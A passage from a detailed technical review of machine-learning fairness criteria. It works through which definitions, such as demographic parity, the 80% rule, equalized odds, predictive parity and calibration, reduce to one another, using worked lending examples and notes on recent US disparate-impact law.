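The last step holds because the actual shares add up to one and the products add up to at most one. If the mutual information is zero, both inequalities must be equalities. Every x is then 1, and any combination that never occurs has a product of zero. This means the variables are independent, so the selection rates are equal. For the bank, the mutual information is about 0.024 bits.

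The equivalence does not hold when predictions take more than two values. Suppose a lender sorts applicants from two groups of equal size into tiers 0, 1 and 2. It puts half of group 1 in tier 0 and half in tier 2, and everyone in group 2 in tier 1.

| Quantity | Bank's yes-or-no predictions | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, group 1 minus group 2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Covariance of prediction and group | −0.045 | 0 |
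| Mutual information | 0.024 bits | 1 bit |
| Selection rate, group 1 minus group 2 | 18 points | −50 points if tier 1 is enough for a loan, +50 if only tier 2 is |

Equal averages and zero covariance are still equivalent, but they no longer imply independence. The tier determines an applicant's group, so the mutual information is a full bit. Independence and zero mutual information also remain equivalent, and either implies equal averages. As *Classification* points out, if a score is independent of the group, so is any yes-or-no decision made by applying one cutoff to everyone. Group-specific cutoffs can make the decision depend on the group. The whole score is independent of the group only if selection rates are equal at every cutoff.

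Zafar and colleagues' training method constrains the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the model's decision boundary, because this covariance is easier to optimize than the selection rate. The distance can take more than two values, so zero covariance in training does not guarantee equal selection rates, and the finished model's selection rates still need to be checked.

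With more than two groups, the covariance between group code and prediction can be zero even when predictions are binary and selection rates differ. For example, it is zero if groups coded 1, 2 and 3 are equally large and have selection rates of 30%, 60% and 30%.

### The 80% rule as a tolerance

The 80% rule uses the same two selection rates but allows a gap between them. The bank fails with a ratio of 0.64. Since group 1's rate is 50%, group 2 would need more than 40 loans per 100 applicants to pass, and it gets 32.

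Equal selection rates give a ratio of 1, so they always satisfy the 80% rule. Unequal rates can also satisfy it, as rates of 50% and 45% do with a ratio of 0.9. Under the reduction, the rule is therefore a relaxation of the absence of disparate impact, and Kingsman's entry for it should describe it as one.

Published versions of the rule also treat a ratio of exactly 0.8 differently. Feldman and colleagues count it as disparate impact, while the p%-rule of Zafar and colleagues allows it, as does the version in *Classification*, which requires a ratio of at least 1 − ε with ε = 0.2. Feldman and colleagues also divide the minority's rate by the majority's, whereas the p%-rule divides the lower rate by the higher. If the minority had the 50% rate and the majority the 32% rate, the bank would pass Feldman and colleagues' test with a ratio of 1.56 but fail the p%-rule with 0.64. *Classification*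 also gives a version that limits the difference between the rates instead of their ratio, and the same pair of rates can satisfy one limit and violate the other.

### What the law does with a gap

The four-fifths figure became federal guidance in 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). Under the guidelines, which were written for hiring and promotion rather than loans, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

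Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, a disparity in selection rates can support a claim but does not by itself establish liability. Suppose 50% of one group and 32% of another pass an employer's test, a ratio of 0.64. A rejected applicant who sues must show that this particular test caused the disparity, and the employer can respond that the test is job-related and a business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

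The choice of numbers to compare also matters. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible for the disparity. In 1991, Congress overrode the decision's rule on who must prove business necessity but left this requirement in place.

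An employer can break the law by trying to close a gap between groups. New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. A developer who adjusts a hiring model by race until selection rates match could face a similar challenge.

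Federal agencies have recently turned against disparate impact doctrine. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, on the ground that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, told the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional because, in the office's view, they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. The office would presume that employment practices are job-related and require employers to show only that a challenged practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A Justice Department press release presents the opinion as part of implementing Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate impact liability. ABC News' *Education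 Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department dropped its own rule in July. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has said it will stop bringing such cases.

The doctrine is still part of Title VII. The opinion binds only the EEOC, and it is not a court ruling or a change in the statute, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Private lawsuits and state-law claims are still possible, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The four-fifths guideline was still in effect when the opinion came out. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

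EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. According to Grazioso and colleagues, a statistical disparity may shift the burden of proof to the defendant but does not by itself amount to discrimination.

### The case against equal selection rates

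The main objection, raised by Hardt and colleagues, is that the formula does not account for who would repay, so even a perfect predictor fails the criterion when repayment rates differ between groups.

The minimum cost in accuracy is easy to calculate. Each extra loan beyond the number of repayers in a group goes to someone who will default, and each loan short of that number leaves out a repayer. A group with base rate p and selection rate s therefore has an error rate of at least |s − p|. If both groups must have the same s, the cheapest choice is the larger group's base rate, and the overall error rate is at least

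(smaller group's share of all applicants) × |p₁ − p₂|.

For the bank, that is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. Even if it knew exactly who would repay, it would have to make 30 mistakes among its 200 applicants. For example, if it lent to 50 people in each group, all 50 in group 1 would repay, but 30 of the 50 in group 2 would default.

The minimum accuracy loss applies to a perfect predictor, and a model that already makes mistakes can lose less. In Kingsman's Adult dataset, 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women have the outcome, an income above $50,000, and women make up 32% of the records. A perfect predictor would have to lose 6.5 percentage points of accuracy to equalize selection rates by sex. The accuracy of Kingsman's models fell from 83.2% to 81.4% when he required nearly equal selection rates by both sex and race. The objection is therefore strong in principle, but the accuracy loss for an ordinary model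 may be modest.

A classifier can also have equal selection rates when its predictions are unrelated to the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an invented mortgage example with 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. One classifier in the example selects 30% of each group, which satisfies the criterion exactly. Within each group, it selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters, so it does no better than a lottery. It classifies 59% of the applicants correctly, while rejecting everyone would classify 72.5% correctly.

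Hardt and colleagues also objected that a decision-maker can choose well in one group and badly in the other. *Classification* points out that when a company hires this way, the badly chosen hires perform worse, and their group looks less able in the company's records. This can happen without malice, because a company that has mostly hired from one group knows more about that group and may have more data on it. The book compares this with the "glass cliff", where struggling firms tend to appoint women and people of color as chief executives and replace them with white men when the firm does badly.

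Equal rates of positive predictions are not always a sensible aim. Grazioso and colleagues note that doctors do not want a model to predict illness equally often for women and men if the disease is more common in one sex.

### The case for them

The objection takes the recorded outcome Y at face value. Often nobody has a record of it. Equal selection rates need only the predictions and the groups, so an auditor can check them without waiting for loans to mature. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) uses demographic parity as its main example partly for this reason, and Bargh and colleagues say it also explains why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the criterion. (*Classification* gives a more mundane reason for its popularity in research: it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.)

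A recorded outcome may itself be someone's earlier decision. The outcome in Kingsman's mortgage dataset is whether the applicant was granted a mortgage, not whether the loan was repaid. Lenders had approved 51.7% of the white applicants and 40.1% of the others. A model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would have no errors to equalize, so it would satisfy equal opportunity and avoid every form of disparate mistreatment while preserving any bias in the approvals. Comparing selection rates would still show the gap, but not whether it was justified.

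However, equal selection rates are not always the right remedy for a biased record. Carey and Wu describe a tool, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. Black patients generally cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they faced more barriers to care. Only 17.7% of the patients selected were Black, and correcting the bias would have raised this to 46.5%. But Black patients made up only about 12% of the people in the study, so their selection rate was already higher than that of white patients. Equalizing the rates would have given Black patients less care, so the tool instead needed a better measure of sickness.

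*Classification* argues that if the recorded outcome Y is too unjust to use for checking a model, it is also too unjust to train the model on, and the right response may be to stop using supervised learning for the task. A supporter of equal selection rates can answer that a bank still has to decide who gets a loan, and that equal rates are a reasonable default if the groups have an equal claim to credit and nobody trusts the records. The disagreement is then about whether the gap in base rates is real. If 50% of one group and 20% of the other really would repay, equal rates mean lending to people who will default or refusing people who would repay. If biased records produced the 20% figure, the unequal selection rates may be the mistake.

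Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ across groups before relying on equal selection rates. The bank needs outcome data it can trust to do this, and if it has that data, it has much less reason to use a criterion that ignores outcomes.

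## Definitions that reduce to equal opportunity and equalized odds

If auditors can trust the recorded outcomes, they would naturally compare how a model treats people across groups who had the same outcome. In binary data, the true positive rate, t, and the false positive rate, f, fully describe that treatment for each group. The definitions below refer to error rates, average scores and loss functions, but nearly all of them reduce to equations in t, f or both.

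### Equal opportunity is already a form of disparate mistreatment

Equal opportunity requires t₁ = t₂. The false negative form of disparate mistreatment requires 1 − t₁ = 1 − t₂, which is the same condition. The three core criteria therefore amount to six equations, one for selection rates and five for error rates, and equal opportunity is one of the five. Zafar and colleagues describe the rival notion from Hardt and colleagues as "equivalent" to their own. That is true if disparate mistreatment means unequal false negative rates and the rival is equal opportunity, or if it means unequal false negative or false positive rates and the rival is equalized odds. It is not true of the overall error form, because the earlier pair of groups both had t = 90% and f = 20% but had overall error rates of 15% and 18%.

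Kingsman trained credit models with equal opportunity and disparate mistreatment as separate objectives. They were distinct only because he measured disparate mistreatment by overall error rate. If he had used false negative rates, it would have been equivalent to equal opportunity, and one of his three objectives would have been redundant. In his mortgage data, before he imposed any fairness objective, true positive rates differed by 6.2 percentage points between white and non-white applicants, while overall error rates differed by 0.4 points.

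Other names for the condition are easier to recognize. "True positive rate parity" states it directly. Verma and Rubin use "false negative error rate balance", which is half of a definition by Chouldechova. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) uses "equalized opportunity" and defines it by false negative rates. In their passage on this criterion, Verma and Rubin misprint the false negative rates of men and women, 0.14 each, as "FPRs".

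### Predictive equality, and who counts as positive

Corbett-Davies and colleagues define predictive equality as f₁ = f₂. Among people with Y = 0, the only wrong prediction is Ŷ = 1, so predictive equality is the false positive form of disparate mistreatment. Kingsman's entry for it is correct. "False positive error rate balance" is the same condition.

Neither predictive equality nor equal opportunity implies the other. The German credit classifier has equal true positive rates for men and women but unequal false positive rates. Berk and colleagues' invented parole tables show the opposite case, in a version where the men's table was tuned to equalize a different error rate. The women's table is unchanged, with both error rates at 40%. The men's table has 800 true positives, 200 false negatives, 200 false positives and 300 true negatives, so their false positive rate is still 40% but their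 false negative rate is 20%.

Predictive equality and equal opportunity have different formulas but may express the same idea. In the bail setting of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a positive prediction leads to detention, and predictive equality protects defendants who would not have reoffended. Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity for the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. If we recode the bail data so that Y = 1 means not reoffending and Ŷ = 1 means release, predictive equality becomes equal opportunity. Berk and colleagues also take equality of opportunity in a recidivism study to concern the people who did not reoffend. They add that the desirable class isn't always obvious, for instance when a model distinguishes arrests for burglary from arrests for buying a gun on someone else's behalf.

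A University of Toronto course page lists "False-positive parity (a.k.a. equal opportunity)", where Y = 1 means that the person reoffended. A reader who matched definitions by name alone would take this to mean equal true positive rates, which is the wrong rate under this coding. It is safest to record both the formula and the coding. Here the criterion is equal false positive rates with Y = 1 for reoffending, which becomes equal opportunity after relabelling.

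The course page's example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica investigated in Broward County, Florida. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020) reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had failed to flag 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants. Because both rates differ between the groups, COMPAS fails equal opportunity whichever outcome is labelled positive. Critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 out of 10 was too low, but Chouldechova found that a substantial imbalance remained at a cutoff of 7.

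Oneto and Chiappa nevertheless think equal error rates were the wrong test for COMPAS. Police concentrate patrols in a few neighbourhoods, often poor and disproportionately non-white, which affects who has a record and who gets arrested again. As with the mortgage approvals in Kingsman's data, a model that predicted those arrests perfectly would pass the test and preserve the pattern. This objection is serious, but it concerns the outcome variable, so it applies equally to every criterion that conditions on Y. A twofold gap in false positive rates is still real.

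### Equalized odds and its synonyms

Equalized odds, or separation, requires both t₁ = t₂ and f₁ = f₂. The earlier proof that independence means equal selection rates gives t₁ = t₂ when applied to repayers alone and f₁ = f₂ when applied to defaulters alone.

Chouldechova's error rate balance requires P(S > s_HR | Y = 0) and P(S ≤ s_HR | Y = 1) each to be equal across both races. When Ŷ replaces the score and cutoff, as in her predictive parity, these are the false positive and false negative rates. Berk and colleagues' "conditional procedure accuracy equality" requires a/(a + b) and d/(c + d) each to be equal across groups, where a, b, c and d are the counts of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. These ratios are the true positive and true negative rates, which are the complements of the false negative and false positive rates, so the definitions differ only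 in which rate they use from each complementary pair.

| Name | Rate among people with Y = 1 | Rate among people with Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds (Hardt and colleagues) | True positive | False positive |
| Error rate balance (Chouldechova) | False negative | False positive |
| Conditional procedure accuracy equality (Berk and colleagues) | True positive | True negative |
| Equal false positive/negative rates (Oneto and Chiappa) | False negative | False positive |

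Verma and Rubin also give "disparate mistreatment" as a synonym for equalized odds. That is too broad, because equalized odds is equivalent only to the false positive and false negative forms of disparate mistreatment together.

Hardt and colleagues plot each group as a point, with f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical. Equalized odds holds when the groups' points coincide, and equal opportunity holds when they are at the same height. The bank's two groups are both at (0.2, 0.8), so they satisfy both criteria. In the German credit data, men are at (0.70, 0.86) and women at (0.55, 0.86), which satisfies only equal opportunity. The COMPAS points, (0.449, 0.720) for Black defendants and (0.235, 0.523) for white defendants, differ in both coordinates and satisfy neither criterion.

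Satisfying the extra equation can make the predictions much less useful. We can see this by comparing group 1 from the bank example with an invented group 4, for which the model works less well.

| | Group 1 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 35 |
| False negatives | 10 | 15 |
| False positives | 10 | 15 |
| True negatives | 40 | 35 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% |
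| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |

Hardt and colleagues give a method for repairing a finished model that uses only its predictions and each person's group. The lender overrides some of the predictions at random, at rates that can differ by group. If both kinds of error count equally, the way to reach equalized odds here with the fewest errors is to refuse one in six of the group 1 applicants whom the model approved and approve one in six of those it refused. On average, 35 repayers and 15 defaulters in group 1 then get loans, the same as in group 4. Group 1's errors rise from 20 to 30, and nobody in group 4 is better off.

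Satisfying equal opportunity alone adds fewer errors. Refusing one in eight of group 1's approved applicants lowers the group's true positive rate to 70% and raises its errors only to about 24. This fits the remark in the paper that the weaker criterion usually leaves the decision-maker with a more useful model.

Random refusals are hard to defend as fair to anyone. The paper's defense is that the lender bears the cost and can avoid it by collecting better data and predicting group 4 as well as group 1. Whether a lender would do that or accept the loss depends on what the data cost. Zafar and colleagues also point out that the method needs each applicant's group at the time of the decision. That information may be unavailable, or the law on disparate treatment may forbid its use.

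A model can also satisfy equalized odds without being useful. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies it because t = f = 0 in every group.

### Average scores: balance for the positive and negative class

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied models that output a probability and not a yes or no. Their "balance for the positive class" requires people with Y = 1 to have the same average score in each group:

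E[S | Y = 1, A = 1] = E[S | Y = 1, A = 2].

"Balance for the negative class" is the same equation with Y = 0. When the score is itself the binary prediction, this criterion becomes predictive equality, as shown earlier. The average score among people with Y = 1 likewise becomes t, so balance for the positive class becomes equal opportunity. Together, the two balance criteria become equalized odds.

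There is a small complication. When Kleinberg and colleagues apply their own framework to binary classification, they don't score people 0 and 1. They sort people into two bins and give each bin a score equal to the share of its members who are positive, so the two scores might be 0.3 and 0.8. The reduction survives this. Call the lower score u and the higher one v. The average among people with Y = 1 is

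vt + u(1 − t) = u + (v − u)t,

and if both groups use the same two scores, the averages are equal exactly when the true positive rates are. The same holds for f. It would fail if each group had its own pair of scores.

With more than two possible scores, the conditions are no longer equivalent, as the next definition shows. They still agree in the German credit data. Applicants with good credit had an average score of 0.72 for both sexes, and their true positive rates were also equal. Applicants with bad credit averaged 0.61 for men and 0.52 for women, and their false positive rates also differed.

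### Donini's ε-fair classifier

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, start from a loss function, ℓ, which measures how bad a prediction is. Their outcomes are −1 and 1, and the model produces a number, h, that counts as a positive prediction when it is above zero. For each group they take the average loss among people with a positive outcome,

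L₁ = E[ℓ(h, Y) | Y = 1, A = 1],

and likewise L₂ for the other group. The model is ε-fair if |L₁ − L₂| ≤ ε.

Whether ε-fair reduces to equal opportunity depends on the loss and on ε. With the hard loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss among people with Y = 1 is the false negative rate. Setting ε = 0 then requires equal false negative rates across groups, which is equal opportunity. With ε = 0.05, the rates may differ by up to five percentage points, so the definition is only a relaxation of equal opportunity. Kingsman lists ε-fair as equivalent to equal opportunity, which is correct for the hard loss with ε = 0, but the entry should state both conditions.

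The other loss in the paper is linear, ℓ = (1 − Yh)/2. Among people with Y = 1, its average is (1 − E[h])/2, so ε = 0 requires equal average outputs across groups. This is balance for the positive class, with h as the score. If h can only be −1 or 1, the linear loss is also 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so both losses give the same criterion.

The difference matters for models that produce graded outputs, which Donini and colleagues train. Suppose every creditworthy applicant in one group gets an output of 0.5, while in the other group half get 2 and half get −1. Both averages are 0.5, so the linear version holds. If positive outputs mean approval, however, the model approves all of the first group's creditworthy applicants and only half of the second's.

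The paper uses the linear loss in training because the hard loss makes the optimization problem very difficult. It proves that the gap in true positive rates exceeds the linear gap by at most a quantity that measures how far outputs are, on average, from their signs. In the example this quantity is 0.5, so the bound allows the full 50-point gap. The paper reports that the quantity was small in its experiments. Checking whether a particular model satisfies equal opportunity still requires its measured true positive rates, which the paper compares under the label "difference of EO".

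If the definition also requires the same closeness for people with negative outcomes, it becomes equalized odds, again with ε = 0 and the hard loss.

### Two entries called "equality of opportunity"

Kingsman lists "equality of opportunity" twice because he took the term from two papers that use it differently. Kusner and colleagues use it for the single equation t₁ = t₂, and Verma and Rubin cite their paper alongside Hardt's for the same condition, so Kingsman is right to reduce it to equal opportunity.

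The other entry comes from *Towards algorithm auditing*, where equality of opportunity is a general outlook: people should have the same opportunities whatever group they belong to. The paper measures it by the average odds difference,

AOD = ½[(f₁ − f₂) + (t₁ − t₂)].

Kingsman reduces the average odds difference to equal opportunity plus the false positive form of disparate mistreatment, which is equalized odds. The formula contains both gaps, but it adds them, so gaps with opposite signs cancel. Groups 1 and 4 above have a false positive gap of −10 points and a true positive gap of +10, so their average odds difference is zero although neither rate is equal. Equalized odds implies a zero average odds difference, but the reverse does not hold, so the measure is a relaxation of equalized odds. The formula is from the 2024 version of the paper, and Kingsman cites the 2021 version. If the earlier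 version has the same formula, his entry needs correcting. The entry would be right if the formula took the absolute value of each gap before adding, because two absolute values sum to zero only if both are zero.

When half the people in each of two groups have a positive outcome, each group's selection rate is ½t + ½f, so the average odds difference equals the gap in selection rates. *Towards algorithm auditing* uses that gap to measure the contrasting ideal, equality of outcome, so reporting both measures on such balanced data adds no information. For example, groups 1 and 4 both have selection rates of 50%, so both measures are zero.

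### Equal base rates do not turn equal opportunity into statistical parity

Verma and Rubin wrongly state that equal opportunity is equivalent to statistical parity (equal selection rates) if good credit is equally common among men and women. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay.

| | Group 1 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 40 |
| False negatives | 10 | 10 |
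| False positives | 10 | 20 |
| True negatives | 40 | 30 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 60% |

The base rates are equal and equal opportunity holds, but the selection rates are 50% and 60%.

The mistake is a natural one. If two groups contain the same share of good applicants, and the bank approves the same share of those, then good applicants who get loans make up the same fraction of each group. But selection rates also count the bad applicants who get loans, and equal opportunity sets no limit on them. With a common base rate p, the difference in selection rates is

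s₁ − s₂ = p(t₁ − t₂) + (1 − p)(f₁ − f₂).

Equal opportunity removes the first term but leaves the second, so the claim also requires equal false positive rates. If two groups have the same false positive rate and the same base rate, with the base rate strictly between 0 and 1, then equal opportunity holds exactly when their selection rates are equal. A model that never approves a defaulter has f = 0 in both groups, so the original claim is true for that model. Without equal false positive rates, the claim also fails in the other direction, because groups 1 and 4 have the same base rate and the same selection rate but true positive rates of 80% and 70%.

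The error affects how Verma and Rubin explain their own results. Their classifier satisfies equal opportunity but gives a good predicted score to 81% of men and 75% of women, and they attribute this to men being more likely to have good credit in the first place. Their published rates allow a check. Solving the selection rate formula for the base rate gives

p = (s − f)/(t − f),

which is 0.11/0.16, or about 69%, for men and 0.20/0.31, or about 65%, for women. Men do have the higher base rate, but not by much. If women kept their own base rate and had the men's false positive rate of 70%, their selection rate would be about 80%, and the six-point gap would shrink to less than one. If they instead had the men's base rate and kept their own false positive rate of 55%, it would be about 76%, and most of the gap would remain. So the gap comes mainly from the classifier's greater readiness to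 predict good credit for men who have bad credit.

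## Definitions that reduce to other forms of disparate mistreatment

Of the five error rates, equal opportunity and equalized odds cover the false negative rate and the false positive rate. The other three are the false discovery rate, the false omission rate and the overall error rate. The false discovery and false omission rates are calculated among people who received the same prediction, and several well-known definitions reduce to one or both of them. Equal accuracy is the only definition on Kingsman's list that reduces to the overall error rate, and his table puts it under the wrong criterion.

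### Predictive parity and the outcome test

Chouldechova's predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values, so it is the false discovery form of disparate mistreatment, as the worked reduction showed. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) calls it "predictive rate parity" and "precision parity", and the software package *Fairmetrics* calls it "positive predictive parity". *Fairmetrics* also includes "negative predictive parity", which requires equal negative predictive values and therefore reduces to the false omission form alone. According to *Classification*, Einhorn and Bass had already considered equal precision in 1971 while studying discrimination in employment testing.

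Verma and Rubin give "outcome test" as another synonym for predictive parity, but Mitchell and colleagues more carefully describe it as a way of assessing predictive parity. The test compares outcomes across groups among people who received the same decision. Zafar and colleagues use the example of New York's stop-question-and-frisk program, in which police stopped pedestrians on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Zafar and colleagues would count it as disparate mistreatment if the share of stops that found a weapon differed by race. If Ŷ = 1 means a stop and Y = 1 means a weapon, this share is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A), the positive predictive value, and the share of stops that found no weapon is the false discovery rate.

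The same paper later says a study of these stops showed higher "false positive rates" for Black pedestrians. That term looks wrong, because a false positive rate would divide by all unarmed pedestrians, including those the police never stopped, and a record of stops doesn't include them.

The outcome test is popular partly because it needs little data. A lender never sees the outcomes of the applicants it refused, a problem called selective labels, so the false discovery rate is the only one of the five error rates that it can calculate from its own records. In pretrial detention, if a positive prediction means detention, the court learns the outcome only for defendants with a negative prediction, so it can calculate only the false omission rate.

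But predictive parity can give the wrong answer about whether a decision-maker holds groups to the same standard. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 60%. In one group, half the approved applicants have a 60% chance and half have a 90% chance. In another, all of them have a 60% chance. The positive predictive values are 75% and 60%, so predictive parity fails even though the lender used the same cutoff for both groups. Suppose instead that the lender set a 75% cutoff for the second group, and everyone it approved there had exactly a 75% chance. The values would then match despite the stricter cutoff. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, because predictive parity compares averages over all approved applicants and not the applicants near the cutoff.

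*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a numerical example with the same feature. A given score means the same probability in both groups, and everyone faces a cutoff of 0.5, but the positive predictive values still differ, at 73.1% and 68.5%.

Predictive parity was also central to the argument over COMPAS. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied to ProPublica that among defendants labelled higher risk, about the same proportion of each race was rearrested. Mitchell and colleagues accept this. Both sides' numbers were correct. When base rates differ, a tool that satisfies predictive parity generally has unequal error rates.

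### Adding the people with a negative prediction

Predictive parity requires only equal positive predictive values across groups. Berk and colleagues' conditional use accuracy equality also requires equal negative predictive values. False discovery and false omission rates are the complements of these values, so conditional use accuracy equality and sufficiency both amount to requiring equal false discovery rates and equal false omission rates across groups.

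The German credit classifier fails conditional use accuracy equality because of the second requirement. Its positive predictive values were nearly equal for men and women, but its negative predictive values were 49% for men and 63% for women. So among applicants predicted to have bad credit, 51% of the men and 37% of the women actually had good credit. Verma and Rubin conclude that the classifier disadvantages some "good" male applicants. But it also predicted good credit more often for men with bad credit than for women with bad credit, so which sex it favors depends on which rate one looks at.

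We can construct a pair of groups that satisfies both requirements by rescaling the columns of group 1's table in the bank example. Multiplying the positive predictions by 0.4 and the negative predictions by 1.6 gives an invented group 6.

| | Group 1 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 16 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 |
| True negatives | 40 | 64 |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
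| False omission rate | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |

Loans to the two groups are equally likely to go bad, and refusals are equally likely to be mistakes. But a creditworthy applicant in group 6 is much less likely to get a loan than one in the other group.

### Two meanings of calibration

Papers use "calibration" for two conditions on a score S. The weak one says that the same score means the same risk in each group:

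P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 2) for every score s.

The strong one says that the score is the risk:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a.

If half of each group's applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, the weak condition holds at that score and the strong one fails. Verma and Rubin call the weak version "test-fairness" or "calibration" and the strong version "well-calibration". Mitchell and colleagues call the strong version "calibration within groups", and *Classification* calls it "calibration by group".

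Verma and Rubin judged that the German credit classifier satisfied the weak version for high scores and the strong version from 0.6 upwards. Among applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% of both men and women had good credit, as both versions require. At a score of 0.1, the shares were 100% for men and 30% for women, which violates both versions, though very few applicants may have scored that low.

In the binary case the score is just the prediction, so s can only be 1 or 0. Substituting Ŷ for S in the weak version gives two equations:

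- **s = 1:** P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2)
- **s = 0:** P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = 2)

The first form requires equal positive predictive values and hence equal false discovery rates. The second form requires equal false omission rates. Weak calibration is therefore equivalent to sufficiency, and Kingsman's entry for calibration, which cites Chouldechova and lists these two forms, is correct.

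The same substitution in the strong version has a very different result:

- **s = 1:** P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = 1
- **s = 0:** P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = a) = 0

Strong calibration requires everyone with a positive prediction to have a positive outcome and everyone with a negative prediction to have a negative outcome. This rules out false positives and false negatives, so only a perfect classifier satisfies it. Groups 1 and 6 satisfy weak calibration but not strong calibration, because 80% of their approved applicants repay, rather than 100%.

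This collapse is a little artificial because it comes from reading the labels 0 and 1 as probabilities. A bank that approves a loan isn't claiming that repayment is certain. *Classification* proves that a score that satisfies sufficiency can be made strongly calibrated by replacing each of its values with the share of people with that score who have a positive outcome. For groups 1 and 6, this means replacing 1 with 0.8 and 0 with 0.2.

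Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, apply the same device to any binary classifier. They replace each prediction with the share of positive outcomes among everyone in both groups who received it. The resulting score is calibrated for the population as a whole. Whether it is also calibrated within each group depends on the differences between the groups in positive predictive value and false omission rate.

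Relabelling does not produce strong calibration for the bank's original groups, 1 and 2, because their gaps are not zero. Together they have 82 approved applicants, of whom 56 would repay, and 118 refused applicants, of whom 14 would, so the new labels are 0.68 and 0.12. But 80% of group 1's approved applicants would repay and only 50% of group 2's, so 0.68 is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2. Relabelling produces strong calibration only where weak calibration already holds. The dictionary in *Classification* marks calibration within groups as equivalent to sufficiency. For predictions that keep the labels 0 and 1, this is true only of weak calibration.

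A good argument for calibration is that if a score of 0.7 means a higher risk in one group than in the other, decisions based on the score are less well justified for one of them. Elzayn and Goldin add that a decision-maker who can see group membership then has an incentive to use it, since it still carries information about the outcome.

A common reply is that calibration is a weak requirement. *Classification* reports an experiment in which a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups, even without a fairness constraint. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores for each group when group membership can be inferred from the data, so requiring calibration may change nothing about how a lender or a court behaves.

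That reply applies to scores, but a yes-or-no decision made from a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, as in the example with 73.1% and 68.5%. So a vendor's statement that its scores are calibrated doesn't show that its decisions have equal false discovery rates.

### Equal accuracy, and an error in Kingsman's table

Mitchell and colleagues define equal accuracy as an equal probability that the decision matches the outcome. With Ŷ for the decision, this is

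P(Ŷ = Y | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = 2).

Within each group, P(Ŷ ≠ Y) = 1 − P(Ŷ = Y), so equal accuracy is the overall error form of disparate mistreatment. Berk and colleagues' overall accuracy equality is the same condition. Verma and Rubin print its formula as P(d = Y, G = m), where d is the prediction and G is gender, with a comma where the conditioning bar should be. As printed, this is the share of all applicants who are both male and correctly classified, which depends on how many men applied. They calculate their reported accuracies within each sex, so the comma must be a mistake.

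Kingsman cites Mitchell and colleagues for equal accuracy and lists it as equivalent to disparate impact, but the cited text doesn't support that equivalence. They discuss equal accuracy under "equal prediction measures", which compare decisions with outcomes, and put demographic parity in a separate group of measures that ignore the outcome.

Examples already in use here refute the entry in both directions.

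| | Accuracy | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 80% | 32% |
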